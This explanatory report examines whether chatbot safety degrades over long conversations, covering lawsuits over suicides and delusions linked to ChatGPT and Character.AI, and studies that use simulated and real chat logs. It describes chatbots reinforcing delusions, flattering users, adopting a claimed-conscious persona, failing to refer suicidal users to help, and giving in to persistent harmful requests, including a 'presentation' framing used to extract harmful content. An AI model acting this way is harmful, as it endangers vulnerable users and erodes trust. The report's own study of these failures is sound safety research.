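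If all 377 flagged messages came from Adam, and each of the 100 referrals answered a different one, about seven in ten flagged messages got no referral. The timing of the referrals would be more informative than their number. If ChatGPT referred him to help regularly in December and rarely in April, or regularly at the start of each chat and rarely at the end, that would support some form of degradation. If the referrals were evenly spread and he learned to get past them, the weakness was present from the start. The full transcripts could settle this, but the public has only the excerpts that the parties have chosen.

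Adam's earlier risk factors are relevant to whether he might have died without ChatGPT. They don't excuse a bad reply, because these safeguards are meant to protect people already at risk.

### Garcia, Brooks and Soelberg

Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed in October 2024 against Character.AI, its founders and Google, is the older case over an adolescent's attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary of the allegations, a 14-year-old boy became addicted to the app, his mental health declined, and he died by suicide less than a year after he began using it.

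In this case, "long" means months of reliance. The plaintiff blamed the design of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate human mannerisms, so the alleged failure was present from the start. The case has little to do with the assistant persona, because a chatbot that stayed perfectly in its assigned character could have deepened the boy's attachment. According to Mondaq, the parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case will not establish whether the design caused the death.

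Allan Brooks, 48, sued OpenAI on his own behalf on 6 November 2025, the same day that lawyers filed six other suits against the company. In the petition that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which brought these and other cases together, his lawyers allege that ChatGPT caused an "AI-related delusional disorder". They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practice. The petition's summary of his case doesn't help in studying the length of a conversation, because it gives no duration or number of messages and doesn't allege that the model behaved well at first and worse later. However, researchers have since analysed the transcript of his long exchange with ChatGPT, which makes his case the best of the four for this purpose.

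The lawyers say the same features made ChatGPT dangerous in all eight of the petition's cases: a memory that stores personal details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, round-the-clock availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". None of these is a loss of safety over time. Even the last is a complaint that ChatGPT prolongs conversations, which would expose a user to more bad replies even if the rate of bad replies never changed.

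Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that her estate had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

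Of the four cases, this is the one in which the plaintiffs most clearly allege growth over time, but the growth was in the man's delusion, which steady sycophancy could cause without any change in the model. Suppose a chatbot agrees with nine out of ten things a user says, from the first message to the last. A user who begins with a vague suspicion, gets agreement, and keeps returning with a stronger one will end up severely deluded, even though the chatbot's rate of agreement never changed. It is unclear from reports of the suit whether the escalation happened in one long chat or across many, although a delusion that builds up suggests repeated use.

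His own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge decided only that the overlap with the state case was too small to justify waiting, and made no findings about what ChatGPT did.

### A case about philosophical themes

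A suit from October 2026 comes closer than the others to alleging thematic drift. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that the conversations changed after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT then allegedly became a kind of philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted, and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. The father counts 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for living well) and "flourishing" over three sessions.

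His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe a healthy boy with no history of mental illness. In their press release, the father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while another lawyer describes months of philosophical conversations. By either account, he used the chatbot repeatedly across separate chats, but apparently much less than Adam Raine did.

If the allegations are right, a recurring theme was part of the harm, and a model trained not to drift into existential philosophy might have kept to photo captions. But the boy had brought up a Stoic author himself, and a good teacher discussing Stoicism would also use the word "flourishing" many times. The gravest allegations are instead that ChatGPT kept talking and alerted no one when he wrote about suicide in late March, and that in April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. A chatbot that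 recognised the purpose of that request would have been safer whatever the two had discussed before. This resembles the failure to connect warning signs that OpenAI described in May 2026 more than a loss of character.

The Habib case also makes it harder to treat the problem as peculiar to GPT-4o, because by April 2026 OpenAI had long since made newer models the default. The eight cases in the petition all involve GPT-4o, but most ChatGPT users had that model at the time, so the cases would cluster there even if it were no worse than other models.

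### Where the litigation stands

Most of the California suits are now coordinated in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination means that one judge manages the preparation of similar cases from different counties, though each may still have its own trial. San Francisco Superior Court approved the coordination on 3 February 2026 for twelve cases, including Raine, Brooks and the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it.

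The latest hearing with press coverage appears to be the one on 24 July 2026. There were about two dozen suits at the time, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge the number could soon reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The judge began planning for litigation that could last years. In October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, including Habib's, and expected them to join the proceeding. On 1 December, Focal News reported that 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. That figure is consistent with the growth since July, but it comes from a single local report, and the court's February order confirms only the first twelve. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), also published on 1 December, describes families who are still finding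 out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, which means the plaintiff must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict liability would not apply. The families argue that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. The question was still open in the coordinated cases at the start of December 2026.

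Rulings on other companies differ on whether an app or its features count as a product. In May 2025 the federal court in Garcia let the design claims proceed. It treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Mondaq describes the ruling more cautiously, as leaving the question open. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that addicted young users, but the court did not accept that the features were products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

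The Garcia distinction is hard to apply to a claim about degradation. ChatGPT's memory and break reminders are clearly features of an app, but a reply is text, which a defendant can call expression. If a model's replies get worse after two hundred turns, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the claim concerns a defect in the product rather than the content of the replies.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, Bernard and Hendrix report. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They say the products build dependency through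 sycophancy and by imitating human emotion. Because a claim that a company misled the public depends on what the company said and knew, the states could win without showing why any conversation went wrong. Researchers would therefore learn little about the cause from a victory.

Other suits fall outside the coordinated group and concern different failures. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports 30 federal complaints from people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of seven other victims had sued in April, alleging that OpenAI failed to notify the police about the alleged attacker. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.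 Counting these suits with the coordinated cases would greatly overstate the number of cases about extended use.

### What the cases can show about cause

A court case can establish that a failure happened. If the Raine transcripts are genuine, ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to a boy whose distress was plain from his messages, and a high average rate of safe responses would not change that. But lawsuits do not show how often such failures happen, because people sue after something has gone wrong. According to the plaintiffs' petition, OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At the rate OpenAI estimated that October, about a million of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes, and some of them will have received bad replies. Thirty-three lawsuits therefore cannot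 show whether a chatbot increases the overall number of suicides or has no effect on it.

Counting lawsuits can also underestimate the number of people harmed. The Raines say they learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched their son's devices. Other families may never have looked, or may have settled privately.

The filings are also less careful than clinical case reports would be. The petition attributes an "AI-related delusional disorder" to the plaintiff or victim in all eight cases, including Adam Raine, although the quotations in his parents' complaint show despair rather than delusion. It gives the age of Joshua Enneking, who also died, as 32 on one page and 26 on another. These slips are a reason not to use the summaries as clinical data, though they have no bearing on whether OpenAI is liable.

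The main gap in these records is that they lack two comparisons. A court wants to know what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that in Adam Raine's case, so a jury will have to rely on experts and its own judgement. The case for persona-stability training depends on a second comparison, between what the model wrote and what it would have written in a shorter conversation or with its persona held steady. A jury could find OpenAI liable without considering this second comparison.

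Unlike the question about Adam, this one can be tested by experiment. With the full logs and the original version of GPT-4o, a researcher could take a message that received a dangerous reply and send it again in an empty chat, then after ten turns of the original conversation, then after a hundred. If the reply is just as bad in the empty chat, length was not the cause. If the reply gets worse as more of the history is restored, the cause was either the length of the history or its content, and replacing the history with harmless text of the same length could show which. Repeating the test with stored memory switched off would indicate how much had carried over from earlier chats.

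The litigation may produce the material for such tests. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to obtain terabytes of electronic records and to question at least 20 company employees. Those records could include the internal evidence behind OpenAI's August 2025 admission. They could equally stay sealed, and a settlement like the one in Garcia would probably keep them sealed.

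## Simulated conversations that track safety turn by turn

Nobody outside the litigation can replay Adam Raine's chats at different lengths, but researchers can simulate conversations and score every reply. Several teams did so in 2026, with conflicting results. Small models facing a persistent user became much less safe within a few replies, while some larger models became more careful as the conversation went on.

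### One harmful request, pursued to the end

The steepest declines appear in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, by Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had a second copy of each model play a user who pursued a single harmful request for the whole conversation, using only persistence. The request was either for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

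In this study, "depth" means a message's position in the conversation. The opening request is depth 0, the model's first reply is depth 1, and the user's next message is depth 2. The model's replies therefore all have odd depths, and depth 101 is its fifty-first reply.

Salmani and Lewis let the conversation branch up to depth 11. The model wrote two alternative replies at each point, and the user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, which produced 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. The number of paths doubles with every turn, so for the longer test they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request instead. The table gives the safe-response rates.

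| Model | Request | First reply (depth 1) | Sixth reply (depth 11) | Fifty-first reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

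In every row, two-thirds to three-quarters of the fall had happened by the sixth reply, and the rest came over the next 45 replies. A fairly short test would have caught most of this weakness, as long as its simulated user kept asking.

The simulated user's messages became safer while the model's replies kept getting worse. Llama Guard rated many of the user's messages unsafe early on, but beyond depth 30 or 40 it rated around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. Without this shift, harder requests could have explained the decline in the replies. If the replies depended only on the latest message, milder messages should have brought the safe-response rate back up. They didn't, so the earlier text probably contributed.

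Salmani and Lewis acknowledge a weak point in this inference. A message can look harmless only because the harmful part is already in the context. For example, "Can you make that clearer?" is innocent unless the previous reply was dangerous.

They also don't claim that length alone caused the decline. They didn't run harmless conversations of the same length for comparison, and repetition, length and earlier concessions all increased together. The share of safe replies can also fall without the model's resistance weakening. Suppose a model has the same small chance of giving in each time the user asks, and keeps complying once it has given in. The share of safe replies will fall throughout the conversation, although a model that has refused forty times is no easier to persuade than it was at the start. To distinguish this from weakening resistance, a study would have to report how often a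 model that has refused so far gives in on the next turn, and how often one that has given in returns to refusing.

### Simulated users in distress

*The Slow Drift of Support* simulates conversations closer to those of most people in distress, who are not trying to break a chatbot's rules. GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients from written profiles, in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. GPT-5.2 also judged the conversations and ended each one when the chatbot first breached a boundary. Breaches included promising that the patient would definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, and presenting itself as the patient's main support.

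Conversations ended in a breach about as often when the patients followed a fixed path from everyday worries to heavier demands (87%) as when they adapted to the chatbot's replies (88%). But the breach came sooner when the patients adapted, after an average of 4.6 exchanges instead of 9.2.

These figures are weaker evidence of a slow drift than the title suggests. If every exchange carried the same 10% risk, about 88% of conversations would reach a breach within 20 exchanges, on average at around the seventh. Breaches on the fixed path came about two exchanges later, so the risk probably rose, but the path was also designed to increase the pressure. The adaptive patients needed half as many exchanges to produce the same share of breaches, which suggests that what the user asks for matters more than how long the conversation has lasted. About half of all breaches were unconditional reassurance,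 a mistake a chatbot can easily make while still playing a kind and helpful assistant.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. One group had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. A comparison group came from forums on subjects like cooking and engineering. For each person, a small model read five posts and imitated the writer in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The scores rose by about 0.02 per turn in the first group and fell by about 0.01 in the second. Scores moved in the same directions in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

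The score measures language, though, and is weak evidence of whether the replies were safe. The classifier learned to tell posts in one set of forums from posts in the other, so it may partly detect the topic, as the authors acknowledge. Someone who describes feeling unreal and gets a sensible answer could still score highly. Language models also wrote both sides of the conversation, and the simulated user might have drifted with any partner.

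The study's most useful result came when Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message at each turn. The scores then fell by almost 0.02 per turn with all three models, although the conversations were just as long as before and the models had not been retrained. The chatbot's replies therefore affected which way the conversation went, and the earlier rise in scores was not an inevitable result of length. The intervention gave the chatbot information about the user, so the result fits OpenAI's 2026 account of missed warning signs at least as well as it fits a loss of character. However, a warning might also bring a model back to its assistant persona.

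### Larger models that became safer

The best evidence against a general decline comes from *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, one of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5 on the ordinary ChatGPT website. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious, and helped Lee keep a log of the evidence.

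The researchers then gave five models the same 12 messages from Lee, on subjects such as stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Each model received the messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Human coders who didn't know which model had written a reply scored its risk and safety from 0 to 3. This is close to the ideal test, which would make the same request early and late in a conversation, but the text in between was delusional rather than harmless.

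GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. But GPT-5.2 Instant improved over 50 turns, with its risk score falling from 0.33 to 0.04 and its safety score rising from 1.71 to 2.71. With no history, it suggested perceptual tests that Lee could use to check whether reality was a simulation. After 50 turns, it refused to design such tests and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

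Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from a safety score of 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after 116. The drop could be noise, since each condition had 12 messages with one reply to each. Some of the late replies were odd, however. In one, Claude took up the identity of Anima again, though much of its advice was still safe, and it urged Lee to get help from other people.

Three other studies from 2026 also found large differences between models:

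- Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held conversations of 20 exchanges with ChatGPT on its website. GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, as in OpenAI's hotline example. GPT-5's referrals increased until near the end.
- Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user sliding into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 treated the situation as a clinical problem by day 6 and mostly kept doing so. GPT-4o took until day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot.
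- Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed a simulated user's delusions in under 5% of replies, while three small open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%.

The messages in Sterna and colleagues' script became more alarming each day, so some models that recognised the crisis late may have done so only because it was obvious by then. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised it early, but on day 3 it advised the user to disengage, which Sterna and colleagues considered premature.

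Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) found in *DelusionEval* that more context still made a newer model less safe. They took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had current models write the next reply. When the researchers restored 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also became more likely to show delusional behaviour and less likely to discourage violence.

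GPT-5.2 improved with context in one study and GPT-5.4 got worse in the other, possibly because the two comparisons started from different amounts of context. Nicholls and colleagues compared some history with none, and the first 50 turns gave the model much evidence that Lee was unwell. The models that Moore and colleagues tested had often seen such evidence already in the 20-message stretch, so the extra 350 messages may have added pressure without much new information. If so, a good model's safety would rise at first and then slowly decline. Claude's scores of 1.96, 2.79 and 2.47 fit that pattern, but three points are far too few to establish it.

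### Early instructions lose influence

The oldest explanation for the decline in safety is that models follow instructions at the start of the context less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a chatbot, usually Llama 2, talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a test question and automatically checked whether the other copy's reply still followed its system prompt. Compliance fell over the rounds, and that copy began to follow its partner's instructions.

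The proposed mechanism involves attention, the weights that a model assigns to all the earlier tokens when it produces a new one. The weights add up to 1. If α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the model writes token t, the share of attention that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = the sum of α(t, i) over all the tokens in the system prompt.

Li and colleagues measured the prompt's share of attention in a small Llama 2 model. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which they called attention decay. If every token had equal weight, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000.

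They presented it as a hypothesis, because they had shown only that the two declines happen together. Artificially increasing the attention to the prompt helped the model keep following it, which gives the hypothesis some support. The Llama 2 model had a context of only 4,096 tokens, so the measurements are now mainly of historical interest. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work from 2026 that found the decline in compliance across several model architectures.

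Attention decay predicts that a model will gradually lose text from early in the context, whether or not the later conversation is harmful, and that repeating the text will help. The text could be a developer's safety instruction or something the user disclosed at the start. The hypothesis doesn't directly predict a loss of safety training, which isn't stored in the context. GPT-4o deteriorated in the study by Nicholls and colleagues even though they gave it no custom system prompt, and therefore no such safety instructions to lose.

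### The model continues from its own concessions

Another explanation, given by Anthropic, is that a model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. If so, replies can get worse even if the user's messages do not, but a long harmless conversation should not make the model less safe. Deleting the bad replies should restore safety, and bad replies inserted from another model should do as much harm as the model's own.

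The diverging curves in Salmani and Lewis's experiment fit this account, but they also fit others. Nicholls and colleagues came closer to testing it, because GPT-5 had written all the bad replies and the other models received them as if they were their own. GPT-4o and Gemini carried on as Anima, while GPT-5.2 and Claude apologised for the earlier replies and changed course. The test of GPT-5.2 came only three months after the GPT-5 conversation, so OpenAI seems to have found a way to make a model much better at recovering from a bad history.

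Gemini's behaviour is also hard to explain as a loss of knowledge. At the end of the full history, the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked each model to assess it. Gemini replied that it had failed to recognise a mental health crisis and had reinforced the delusions. It could still identify the danger after 116 turns, but had not acted on it until the researchers changed the subject.

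Earlier concessions probably don't explain all of the safety loss. Moore and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for how often the previous replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages were still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour, 6 points more relational behaviour such as expressions of romantic attachment, and 4 points less discouragement of harm.

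### The model adopts the user's beliefs

The third possibility is sycophancy that grows as the conversation continues. The user states a belief, the model accepts it for the sake of the discussion, and after enough turns the model reasons from it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour, cites earlier work in which models often adopted a user's view under sustained pressure. If this explanation is right, safety should decline only when the user holds beliefs that a good reply would question, and an equally long and distressing conversation without such beliefs should stay safe.

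Aquilina and colleagues wrote 30 personas and simulated each one with and without a delusion, with distress rising on the same schedule in both versions. The conversations had 16 exchanges, and in the last four the user talked about self-harm or harming others. The researchers scored the replies with measures from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier benchmark for delusion reinforcement. In those last four exchanges, the small open-weight model OLMo-3-7B referred the user for help in 37.2% of replies without the delusion and only 8.3% with it. When asked to rate the user's distress, the models recognised it about equally well in both versions, but they often failed to act on it in their replies.

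Both versions were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The pace at which distress rose also made no difference on average. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer referrals to help (−0.44), while in the others they correlated with slightly more (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. The correlation can't prove this, because a model that readily accepts premises may also tend not to intervene.

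Moore and colleagues found no clear effect of length on sycophancy, which appears to contradict this account. But their sycophancy category covers behaviour such as attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. They measured endorsement of delusions separately, and it did increase. Nicholls and colleagues likewise found that flattery did not consistently rise and fall with risky behaviour. Agreement about what is real seems to grow with context more than praise does, so a developer who trained a model only to stop flattering people could miss it.

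These explanations are compatible with one another and with persona drift. When GPT-4o became Anima, it accepted Lee's beliefs, continued its earlier replies and abandoned the assistant persona at the same time. Measurements inside the model may help to distinguish these causes, and researchers have measured persona drift this way in therapy-like chats.

### Small models, automated judges and artificial users

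Salmani and Lewis's models are small, and their results shouldn't be applied to the strongest commercial chatbots, given the gap between GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models in *Lost in Delusion*. But larger models aren't always safer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviour in 64.1% of its replies in *DelusionEval*, compared with 56.0% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

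Most of the studies also tested models through a developer interface, without the product's own safeguards. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios through the developer interface and on the website. They found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse there. The developer version of GPT-5 had also shifted from mostly harmful behaviours to mostly protective ones between August and October 2025, under the same name.

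Automated judges make mistakes, but a constant error rate would not create a decline by itself. A judge that becomes stricter as the conversation gets darker is a more serious problem, because it could rate an unchanged reply as worse at turn 80 than at turn 2. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this risk and relied on one classifier with no human check. Moore and colleagues' judge matched human ratings 78% of the time. Human graders also disagree with each other. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the scores from each exchange's two human graders had a correlation of only 0.41.

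The largest limitation is probably that the users are simulated. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line. It then kept typing as it reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, and ChatGPT responded as if nothing were strange. A real person might have ended the conversation, or ignored the advice and come back the next night. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user had a fixed goal and never gave up, but someone in distress may want comfort more than any particular answer. The 15% in their table is therefore not an estimate of how often a chatbot responds safely to a person in crisis.

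Fixed histories avoid some of these problems but create others. In Sterna and colleagues' script, the user sends the same day 8 message whatever the model wrote on day 7, so good advice can't change what the user says next. In replayed conversations, a model has to continue a history that it might never have produced. Letting the user respond freely is more realistic, but a weak model then makes its own test harder by encouraging the user, which makes comparisons between models less fair.

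These experiments show that a bad history can make many models less safe, and that some models resist it. The effect of length alone is still unmeasured, because none of the experiments put the same request after a long stretch of harmless talk, and OpenAI has published no such comparison from its own long-conversation tests. The experiments also left out memory from earlier chats.

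## What records of real conversations show

Chat records come from real users, which removes the main weakness of simulations. But researchers who study these records can't control what people write or who keeps chatting, so any effect of conversation length is hard to isolate.

### A mental-health chatbot in tests and in use

Ash is a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it through four published safety tests and audited 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot. The team drew the conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data, and a conversation needed only three messages to qualify.

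Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Its model is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner with the same information. The audit counted a failure when a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither safeguard provided resources. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of risk. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had missed.

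The judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians found real risk in 80 of the other 344, and Ash's model had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report the failure rate as 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but that total includes 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk and 456 in which the classifier had already intervened. A rate of 3 in 80, or about 4%, better measures how the model's own replies performed.

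Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random. Six involved risk, and Ash offered resources in all six. The paper concludes that failures probably occur in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. That is a weak guarantee because only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, and six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 46% among the people who needed help.

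The published tests measured something else, so they can't be said to have predicted these results. They used Ash's model without the classifier or banner, and mostly measured whether it would supply harmful content. It did so in 0.4% of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm, or 10% when the tester added "This is for a presentation". Three versions of GPT-5 did so in 12% to 44% of replies to the original prompts. On two of the other tests, nearly every model scored close to 100%. The audit checked only whether a user in danger got crisis resources, so a reply that gave a hotline number and then something harmful would have passed. The audit also covered only Ash, so it can't show whether the tests rank chatbots in the right order.

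The audit found language that a tester would be unlikely to invent. One user had created a private code in which shapes meant self-harm and colours meant the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but Ash's model recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources. The earlier conversation made this reply safer, but it is unclear how often that happens because the paper doesn't break its results down by conversation length.

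### The chats of people who say they were harmed

The largest published analysis of harmful chats is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, led by researchers at Stanford University. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers found many of them through a support group and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

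The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They used a Gemini model to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. It did much worse on some of the most serious codes. The human majority agreed with three of the ten messages it flagged as facilitating violence, and with three of the ten it flagged as facilitating self-harm.

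The average participant's chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29% of its messages and brought in metaphysical themes such as awakening or consciousness in 42%, and these themes appeared in every log. Some conversations drifted into them from other topics. One person began by asking for career advice, moved on to spiritual life and romance, and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. In another log, the chatbot's mystical physics was on topic, because the person had asked for mind-blowing insights about mind and reality. The study has no comparison group of people who chatted as much and came to no harm, so it can't show whether 42% is unusual.

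The figures on crises are uncertain. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of its responses to them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged them, 33% and 17%. The lower one may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Neither figure is reliable, given how often the annotator was wrong about these codes.

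The study is widely read as evidence about long chats, and its abstract suggests that safeguards around romance and claims of sentience may degrade over many turns. The evidence is a regression, fitted separately for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

In the regression, messages expressing romantic interest had more than twice as much conversation still ahead of them. But the number of messages remaining is the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come. Because the regression adjusts for that fraction, the differences that remain are mostly differences in total length. So the result means roughly that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. It doesn't show that they become more common as a conversation goes on, or that they keep it going. The researchers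 say that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

The paper reports no rate of harmful replies by turn. Any such rate would depend heavily on a few people, because three participants supplied 57% of the messages. The median conversation had 14 messages, while the longest had 5,067. Most participants used chatbots for many months across many chats, so the harm they suffered can't be attributed to single long conversations. In an article from Stanford University (2026), the researchers partly blame training that makes chatbots please and validate people. Such training would affect replies from the first turn.

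### Allan Brooks's transcript

Brooks, who later sued OpenAI, gave his full transcript to Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left the company in late 2024. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* puts the episode at 21 days in May 2025, which works out to about 14 hours a day. Anyone who chats that much is probably sleeping badly, and lack of sleep can itself bring on or worsen mania and psychosis.

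A million words is also more than the largest current Claude context can hold. At some point, the beginning of the conversation must have dropped out of ChatGPT's context. After that, the amount of text the model processed for each reply would have stayed about the same however long Brooks continued, so the growing length of the transcript can't explain any later decline.

Brooks had no history of mental illness, so his delusion is harder to attribute entirely to an existing disorder. Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler, who was not in crisis, found the transcript persuasive enough to begin doubting his own expertise. Brooks escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini. This looks like an informal version of the fresh-chat test, but he had changed both the model and the context, and either could have made the difference.

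### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest attempt to establish the direction of influence between users and chatbots from logs. It used almost the same messages from the same 19 people's conversations, with each message labelled for whether it endorsed a delusion. Users endorsed a delusion in 15% of their messages, about half the chatbots' rate.

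They then modelled how each delusional message changes the chance of another. For a chatbot's reply, the model is

log-odds of a delusional reply = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where log-odds is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is delusional divided by the probability that it isn't. The quantity z₁ goes up whenever the user endorses a delusion and then fades with each further reply, and z₂ does the same for the chatbot's own delusional messages. The β values set how strongly each one counts. A matching equation covers the user's messages.

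| Influence | Immediate strength (β) | Replies until it halves | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
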